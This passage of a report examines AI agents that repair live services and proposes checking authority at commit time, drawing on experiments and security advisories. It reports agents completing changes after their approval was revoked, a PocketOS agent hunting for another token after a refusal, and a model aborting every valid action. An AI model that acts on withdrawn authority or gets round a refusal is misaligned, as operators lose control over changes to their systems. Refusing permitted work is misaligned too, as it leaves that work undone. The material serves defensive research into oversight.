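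The 22 evaluations also differ in how much they can show about a live service. A benchmark with deliberately created faults can show which agent identifies more of them. Old incidents from a real company are more realistic, but someone has already worked out which logs belong to each incident and what caused it, so these tests have the benefit of hindsight, as Zhao and colleagues point out. During a real outage, the agent may have to act before the most useful evidence has arrived.

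### How well agents carry out repairs

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still be unable to repair it. Takayama's test showed this with two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, he deleted the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan that included adding a rule of the right kind, which suggests it had diagnosed the fault correctly. It could not carry out the plan because that operation was not on AWS's list.

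The second fault broke the route to a NAT gateway, which lets private servers reach the internet. The agent proposed a new route, Takayama approved it, and the application recovered. This one repair of a prepared fault shows that the approval process works, but not how often the agent would choose the right repair during an unfamiliar outage.

In the payment example, restarting the service makes customers' payments work again for a few minutes, even if the agent hasn't found out why they were slow. A benchmark that checks the service immediately would count the restart as a success, while one that waits an hour would count it as a failure. Repair tests should therefore measure whether the service stays healthy and whether the agent damaged anything else.

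STRATUS, a research system from 2025, treats a group of commands as a transaction and checks the infrastructure after running them. If the infrastructure is in a worse state than before, STRATUS reverses the commands and can try a different repair. Its developers reported a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on repair tasks from AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of faults that researchers create on test systems. This is good evidence that being able to undo a mistake helps an agent find a repair. However, we can't tell from the ratio how many repairs still failed, and the test systems had no customers waiting for service to return.

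The survey by Zhao and colleagues includes two systems with write authority. Researchers had tested one in interactive test environments and the other in a user study. Neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in live operation that measured both recovery and harmful side effects. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much downtime autonomous repair saves after subtracting the downtime it causes.

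### Speed, approval and reversible repairs

The case for autonomous repair is strongest when a failure is expensive and the right action is obvious. If one of ten payment servers has stopped responding, every minute spent looking for an approver costs sales, and a restart is unlikely to make matters worse. Teams also have more to look after, and some get more alerts than people could examine one by one. Stevens reports that some of NeuBird's customers were getting millions of alerts a day and that one had 900 people in a chat channel for sorting incidents.

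NeuBird makes a much stronger claim for security patches. Its president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, told SiliconANGLE, whose video studio was a paid media partner of the conference, that its agent can cut the time for rolling out a patch from a week to seconds, with customers' "approvals and gates". Nobody can read a patch in a few seconds, so any human approval would have to come beforehand or cover a whole class of patches. Much of the delay in a careful rollout comes from watching a few servers before changing the rest. Cloudflare skipped that step when it changed its security tool in December 2025, and the change caused an outage.

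Approval can stop a wrong diagnosis from becoming a harmful change. Suppose the agent wrongly attributes the slow checkout to the payment database and fails over to a spare copy that is several minutes behind. The original fault remains, and recent payments are now missing. When the agent could only give advice, the same mistake would have wasted some of the engineers' time.

The choice depends on the action. Let $c$ be the cost of each minute of outage and $w$ the number of minutes spent waiting for approval. Let $q$ be the probability that the proposed change is harmful, $r$ the share of harmful proposals that the approver catches, and $H$ the cost of a harmful change. Waiting is worthwhile when

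$$qrH > cw.$$

Suppose an outage costs the bookseller £10,000 an hour and approval takes six minutes, so waiting costs £1,000. If 5% of proposed database failovers are harmful, each harmful one would cost £50,000, and the approver catches 80% of them, approval prevents an average loss of £2,000 per proposal and is worth the wait. If a mistaken restart of one payment server costs £1,000, approval at the same rates prevents an average loss of only £40, so the agent should restart the server without waiting for approval.

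At 3 a.m., a 30-minute wait costs £5,000. On these figures the agent should also fail over the database without asking, which is hard to accept if the 5% is a guess. The company would do better to pay for a second on-call engineer or find a safer repair.

The middle position is to approve a short list of reversible actions in advance and require a new decision for everything else. Zhao and colleagues define a similar level of authority, in which people set the policy and review exceptions, and the agent may carry out only approved, reversible actions within fixed limits. This level also requires a trial on a small part of the system, a check of the result and a switch that stops the agent. AWS's agent and Azure's agent in Review mode have less authority because they ask for approval each time. Azure's agent in Autonomous mode can have more, unless the customer narrows its permissions, because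 Azure's command-line tool includes many irreversible actions.

For the bookseller, the list might include restarting one payment server at a time, adding up to four servers and switching off the book recommendations on the checkout page. The teams could add a rollback once they have rehearsed it and made sure that old releases can read new records. Failing over the database would stay off the list.

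Deciding whether an action is reversible takes care, because its effects can remain after the agent undoes it. Even a restart can cause harm. Reddit's replacement cache servers, for example, started empty and sent their load to the databases. An agent can remove servers it has added, but the company still pays for the hour. If the agent switches off fraud checks to speed up payments, it can switch them on again, but it can't take back the fraudulent orders that went through in between.

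Before changing a setting, the agent should save the old value and decide what result would count as an improvement. Before reversing the change, it should check that the setting still has the value it left. An engineer may have corrected the setting by hand, and restoring the old value would erase that correction.

Undoing a change also changes the system, so the agent needs authority to do it. Suppose an agent adjusts a payment setting at 03:05, the engineer closes the incident at 03:10, and errors appear at 03:20. If the agent lost all its permissions at closure, it can't restore the old setting. The engineer could delay closure until the agent has finished checking its last change. Or the company could let the agent keep permission to reverse only its own changes from that incident for 30 minutes after closure.

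## Checking authority at the moment a change takes effect

Closing an incident stops an agent only if news of the closure has reached the system that carries out the agent's next change. Most of the controls described so far check authority earlier, when a pipeline starts or when an agent asks for a credential. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes making the deciding check at the last point where a service can still withhold the change, and calls this commit-time authorisation because programmers "commit" a change when they make it durable.

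In his opening example, an agent reads an approval and prepares to deploy a new release. The owner then revokes that approval, which was the only one, but the release, its target and its specification stay the same. The receiving service compares version numbers, a common way to avoid overwriting somebody else's work. It finds no difference, so it deploys the release and the agent completes its task without authorisation. At DynamoDB the facts about the system were out of date, whereas here only the permission is.

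Similar faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories about faults, since repaired, in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In five, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw, for example, could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it, or carry out a queued action after the policy had become stricter. In the other twelve, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command with different arguments. Thirteen of the seventeen concern OpenClaw, and advisories record only the faults that someone found, so they can't show how common the problem is.

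### Five parts of one justification

Under commit-time authorisation, a service applies a change only if it has a complete justification for it. A justification has up to five parts:

- **A live grant.** Someone entitled to approve the change has approved it, and the approval is still in force.
- **Current premises.** The facts on which the approval relied still hold, such as the version of the file that the approver saw.
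- **Ready dependencies.** Any earlier step that the change must wait for has finished, such as a backup.
- **An exact binding.** The request matches the approved change in its target, operation and content.
- **An eligible path.** Nobody has cancelled or replaced the branch of work that is making the change.

Every policy must require the grant and the binding. It can leave out the other three where they don't apply.

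The binding needs more than a record that somebody agreed. *Guarded Commits* (2026), which proposes a similar check for agent workflows, points out that a log entry saying "Alice approved" doesn't identify which artifact or policy version she approved. The entry may help an investigator later, but a service can't compare it with the request it is handling.

A single justification must meet every requirement by itself. Santos-Grueiro shows why with the example of a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket while it is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is never revoked, but it was given for version 7.

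| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Live | Revoked |
| Ticket version it was given for | 7, now out of date | 8, current |
| Enough by itself | No | No |

A program that checks each part separately finds a live grant in approval 3 and a premise that matches version 8 in approval 4. Both claims are genuine and current, so the program allows the change, although no approval for version 8 is in force.

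Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of justifications on offer and $\text{ok}(J, s)$ mean that justification $J$ satisfies part $s$. The faulty program tests

$$\forall s\ \exists J \in \mathcal{C}:\ \text{ok}(J, s),$$

while commit-time authorisation requires

$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}\ \forall s:\ \text{ok}(J, s).$$

To enforce the second condition, every service that signs a claim also signs the identifier of the justification the claim belongs to, and the check rejects any set of claims with mixed identifiers. The rule can also help the agent, because if approval 4 were still live, the change could go ahead on that approval alone, despite the outdated approval 3. Santos-Grueiro constructed the only cases with mixed approvals, and none of the seventeen advisories describes one.

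### A maintenance window as a premise

Santos-Grueiro's experiments don't include a maintenance window, but the scheme can cover one if "the window is open" becomes a premise and the change calendar issues the claim. When the database writes the change, it can then check the grant to confirm that the change is still approved, the binding to confirm that the approval covers this target and this kind of action, and the premise to confirm that the window is open. Together, these checks apply the working test for a change inside its window.

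In the bookseller's Saturday freeze, the database would then refuse the migration at 01:00 on Sunday, even though nobody had withdrawn Thursday's approval.

The rule against mixing also applies here. Suppose the freeze has an exception at 01:00 for renewing the shop's security certificate. The calendar correctly reports an open window, and the migration's approval is still valid. A program that checked the two separately would run the migration during the freeze. Commit-time authorisation would refuse it, because the calendar issued its claim for the certificate renewal.

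The calendar and the database are usually separate programs, so a freeze can begin after the database reads the calendar but before it writes the change. Santos-Grueiro tested five designs against this gap in 300 runs, using an approval service and a ticket service. In one set of runs, the approval disappeared just after a successful check while the ticket stayed at version 7. A version check and two designs that reread the approval before writing all allowed the change. Only a design with reservations blocked it. All fifteen runs of each combination gave the same result because the design and the timing determined the outcome, regardless of what the model did.

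A reservation is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. The approval service issues it only if the approval is still valid, and the ticket service uses it up in the same atomic step as the write. The bookseller could keep its approvals and calendar in one service, which would also issue the reservations.

A reservation can remain valid after the permission behind it has ended. If it lasts for time $\tau$ and each clock is within $\epsilon$ of the true time, the change can take effect up to $\tau + 2\epsilon$ after the service issued the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds. If a window is scheduled to close at 03:00, the calendar can make every reservation expire by then, but it can't do this for a freeze that someone declares without warning at 02:15. The bookseller could shorten reservations, or tell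 its staff that a freeze takes full effect ten seconds after they declare it.

### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

A check at the service would matter less if agents reliably noticed when they lost their authority. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved changing records on local services. The prompt told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Some runs gave the agent no signal, some included a notice with the result of the preparation step, and some provided a tool for looking up the current status.

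The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed its task by making an unauthorised change on services that didn't check authority. There were 36 runs for each model and signal. Anthropic's API refused many requests to Claude Fable 5, so the model's row covers only the runs it answered.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs that used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
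| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

The test's design partly explains the high counts without a signal. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent could not have used its ordinary tools to find out what had changed, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have found out by rereading the records. GPT made an unauthorised change in 8 of those 14 cases, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

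A notice helped a great deal when it arrived in time, but twelve of Qwen's fifteen failures happened because it sent the write together with the preparation request, before any notice could reach it. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical until the notice arrived. Sonnet's unauthorised completions fell from 29 to none across 34 pairs, and Gemma's fell from 32 to 8 across 32 pairs. This is good evidence that the notice caused the improvement, though all 18 tasks were synthetic and each ran only once per condition.

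The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it in nearly every run. A freeze calendar that agents can read but don't have to check is a similar tool. Going by these figures, a company should expect some agents never to check the calendar, even if they have access to it and a written instruction to respect it.

Even a careful agent can check its authority too early. In another test, Santos-Grueiro used LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, to pause each write until a person approved it. The ticket changed during the pause. After the approval, LangChain ran the write without checking the ticket again, and the model had no turn in which to notice the change. All 28 writes in this test went through without authority. In matched runs, a check at the moment of writing blocked all 28.

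Leaving the decision to the model can also stop valid changes. In a simpler test, the models were shown explicitly whether an action's authority was still valid and could only commit or abort. GPT committed only 4 of the 215 actions flagged as no longer valid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Its outputs cited the need for a further check, which the test didn't allow. Qwen committed all 54 valid actions, but also 207 of the flagged ones.

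Ordinary measures of success can hide unauthorised changes. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, and withdrew it just before the first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change every time, and the test's official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database. A company that judges its operations agents by completed tasks could also miss unauthorised changes.

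### Twelve releases to production

A second study used longer tasks on OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. Each model fixed old bugs in the Requests software library, tested the fix, and published it through a release service with separate approvals for production and staging. The instructions included a command for checking an approval's status and a direction to publish to staging if the agent lost its approval for production.

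GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did four runs under each condition, making twelve runs per condition. When the test silently revoked the production approval and the release service checked only the state of the code repository, all twelve fixes reached production. The code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval as it published, none of the twelve revoked releases reached production. In the twelve runs with a valid approval, the same service let every release through.

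A service that doesn't check approvals will publish after a revocation, so the difference between twelve and none mainly confirms that the check works. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. Eleven published to staging, where they had a separate valid approval, and one stopped. None had looked up the approval status before its first attempt. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs and mostly failed earlier, even when nothing had been revoked, so their results provide little evidence of how they respond to refusal.

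These agents did better than the one at PocketOS, which searched for another token. But their instructions gave them a permitted alternative, and they couldn't reach the production repository from their environment. The study can't show what an agent will try when a refusal leaves it with no permitted action and a spare token is available.

Stopping isn't always the best response to a refusal. In the 18-task study, 42 of the protected runs for each model left a permitted way to continue, such as refreshing an outdated fact. GPT found it in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 that its provider answered. A service that refuses an agent should give the reason. If the window is closed, the service could return the next opening time so that the agent can reschedule the work instead of abandoning it or trying another route.

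### What the check costs

Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average to admit a change than a simpler program that made the same checks and used the same reservations. It added less than a millisecond to a complete path that lasted 47 to 57 milliseconds. Because both programs made the same checks, the difference comes only from CommitGate's general format. For a company that checks nothing today, more of the roughly 50 milliseconds would be added delay. Either delay is negligible for a database migration or a server restart.

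Refused changes can add much more overhead. When sixteen workers tried to update the same record at once, only one in sixteen succeeded, because the first write changed the record's version and the other fifteen permissions were tied to the old one. Short reservations also expire before busy services can use them. When the workers had separate records, about 95 to 97% of changes completed with 100-millisecond reservations, and nearly all did with 300-millisecond ones. A longer reservation wastes less work but keeps a revoked permission usable for longer.

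An agent can even invalidate its own approval. In the LangChain tests, all five models sent two writes together, both approved at version 7. The first write created version 8, so the protected service refused the second. The bookseller would have the same problem if it split its migration into ten batches and required the database to stay at the version the approver saw, because the first batch would block the other nine. The bookseller should instead use a premise that the migration doesn't alter, such as the version of the migration plan.

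### Lost replies and repeated changes

Suppose the bookseller's agent asks for two extra servers and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The cloud provider may have added the servers or may never have received the request. If the agent tries again, the shop could end up with four extra servers instead of two.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) gives each approved action a single-use allowance. A gateway between the agent and the target marks the allowance as used before it sends the request. If no reply comes, the gateway tries to record the result as unknown, and the allowance stays used. The agent may ask what happened, but it can't send the request again. In one test, a mock target made a change and then returned an error. The gateway refused the agent's second call, even though that call had a new request number, and the target made only one change.

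Santos-Grueiro's scheme uses up a reservation but leaves the original approval in force, unless the policy makes that approval single-use too. An agent could therefore obtain a second reservation and repeat the change. The repeat would fail if the first attempt had altered a premise, such as the version of a ticket, but adding servers might not alter any premise.

The system in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) also records the permission as taken before it makes the outside call, and it sends the target a key that identifies the attempt. A target designed to handle repeated requests recognises the key and returns the earlier result without making the change again. This is more convenient for the agent, but many older systems don't recognise such keys. KedgeFlow lets the bookseller avoid a duplicate even with those systems, though the result could remain unknown until an engineer checks the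 servers.

He and Yu also distinguish three levels at which a condition can apply to a change:

- At level A, the target tests the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step.
- At level B, something tests the condition just before the request goes out, so the condition can fail while the request is travelling.
- At level C, the effect becomes visible only after the target has accepted the request.

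If a freeze begins while a request is in transit, only level A can stop the change, and only if the target's condition covers the freeze. The other two levels require the permission to be valid when the request is sent, which may be minutes before the change takes effect. KedgeFlow's present software guarantees only that the permission is valid at sending, and it refuses requests that require it to be valid when the change takes effect. Revoking the permission can't withdraw a request that a remote service has already accepted.

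A condition checked at the target can also prevent two approved changes from doing harm together. He and Yu describe a service with three machines that needs two of them to keep running. One agent has approval to remove the first machine, and another has approval to remove the second. Each approval was reasonable when someone gave it, and limiting each to a single use doesn't stop the two changes because each has its own approval. If the target rejects any removal that would leave fewer than two machines, the second request fails. KedgeFlow doesn't yet coordinate separate approvals in this way.

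The tests of single use are convincing within their limited scope. In 6,560 attempts to claim 82 allowances, exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance, and 32 simultaneous calls to the gateway produced only one change. But the tests ran on one computer with a mock target and didn't include crashes or a real cloud service. He and Yu also show that a harmful action goes ahead if the policy allows it.

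### What the check cannot see

Every route to the system must pass through the check. A check in PocketOS's own software, for example, would not have stopped the agent's direct call to Railway. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a check near the model has information about the task but is easier to bypass than one near the database, which often has only the identity of the credential's holder. Commit-time authorisation puts the check at the database and sends the task information with the request as signed claims. This works only if the database, or a service that guards every write to it, can read those claims.

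The policy must also name every fact that affects whether a change is allowed. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a similar check that, in testing, blocked all 4,403 changes that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. On a test suite written by other researchers, the same check let through a quarter of the invalid changes in 2,560 attacks, because the suite included conditions that the check didn't represent. If the bookseller's policy leaves out the calendar, even a careful check of the other four parts will allow a change during a freeze.

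Shu also ran a reimplementation of a check called CommitGuard on the outside suite, and it let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro treats this as a test of CommitGate and objects that it used a different policy and a different enforcement point. The objection is fair, and the figure is weak evidence about CommitGate, but it does show how much the result depends on what the policy contains.

The services that supply the claims must be honest and correct. When Santos-Grueiro made the part of his software that looks up current facts falsely report that everything was in order, the preliminary check passed on all three test systems. His computer-checked proofs assume, but do not show, that issuers are honest and that every route is completely controlled. When a change depends on an approved window, permission to edit the calendar is therefore as sensitive as permission to approve changes.

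### Authority during long tasks

An agent may work for hours on one instruction. Surapani and colleagues call the loss of authority during such work "authorization decay", and observe that a call that was valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth. The user may have changed the instructions, the task may already be complete, or the data may have become more sensitive. Setting an expiry time on the agent's credential does little to prevent this, because the credential can still work after the task is finished, or expire halfway through a task that is still wanted.

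A review of 89 sources proposes remedies including single-call credentials, limits on the number of uses, checkpoints where the agent must obtain authority again, and confirmation by a person before serious actions. It warns that too many approval requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad, lasting approvals. It does not measure how often authority decays. Commit-time checks could reduce approval fatigue, because a program can confirm at every step that the window is open and the approval is still valid, and involve a person only when either check fails.

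A long change is still a problem because it takes effect more than once. If the database checks authority only when a half-hour migration begins, the migration can finish after the window closes. If it checks before every batch, it will refuse the first batch after the window closes and may leave the migration half done. Santos-Grueiro limits commit-time authorisation to deciding whether a change may happen and leaves out recovery. The bookseller would therefore have to approve the rollback in advance as a separate change, with a window that closes later than the migration's.

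Work already in a queue is harder to stop. Suppose the bookseller closes an incident at 03:10, cancels the agent's task and revokes its credential. A restart the agent requested at 03:09 may still be waiting in another service, which has accepted the request and won't check the credential again. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that pauses and cancellations in common agent frameworks do not always stop a run's other actions.

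Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out a procedure for ending authority in such cases:

1. Record that the old authority has ended, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Have every service that could still make a change put up a barrier against requests that rely on the old authority.
3. Account for everything those services accepted before their barriers went up, including messages in transit between them.

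Some of the queued work, such as a nightly backup that uses the same worker, may have separate, valid authority. It can continue if it switches explicitly to that authority.

In their tests, a scheduled change still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only recorded the end of the authority. The change was rejected in two runs that also put up a barrier. The suite has only 17 scripted runs, so it illustrates the procedure more than it proves that it works in practice.

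The barrier doesn't undo or interrupt changes that a service accepted earlier, so some may still take effect after 03:10. If a service can't report what it has accepted, Zhu and Wang classify the result as indeterminate, however long the operators wait. The bookseller's engineer would then know that she had closed the incident, but she would have to check the payment service herself to find out whether the agent's last restart was still pending.
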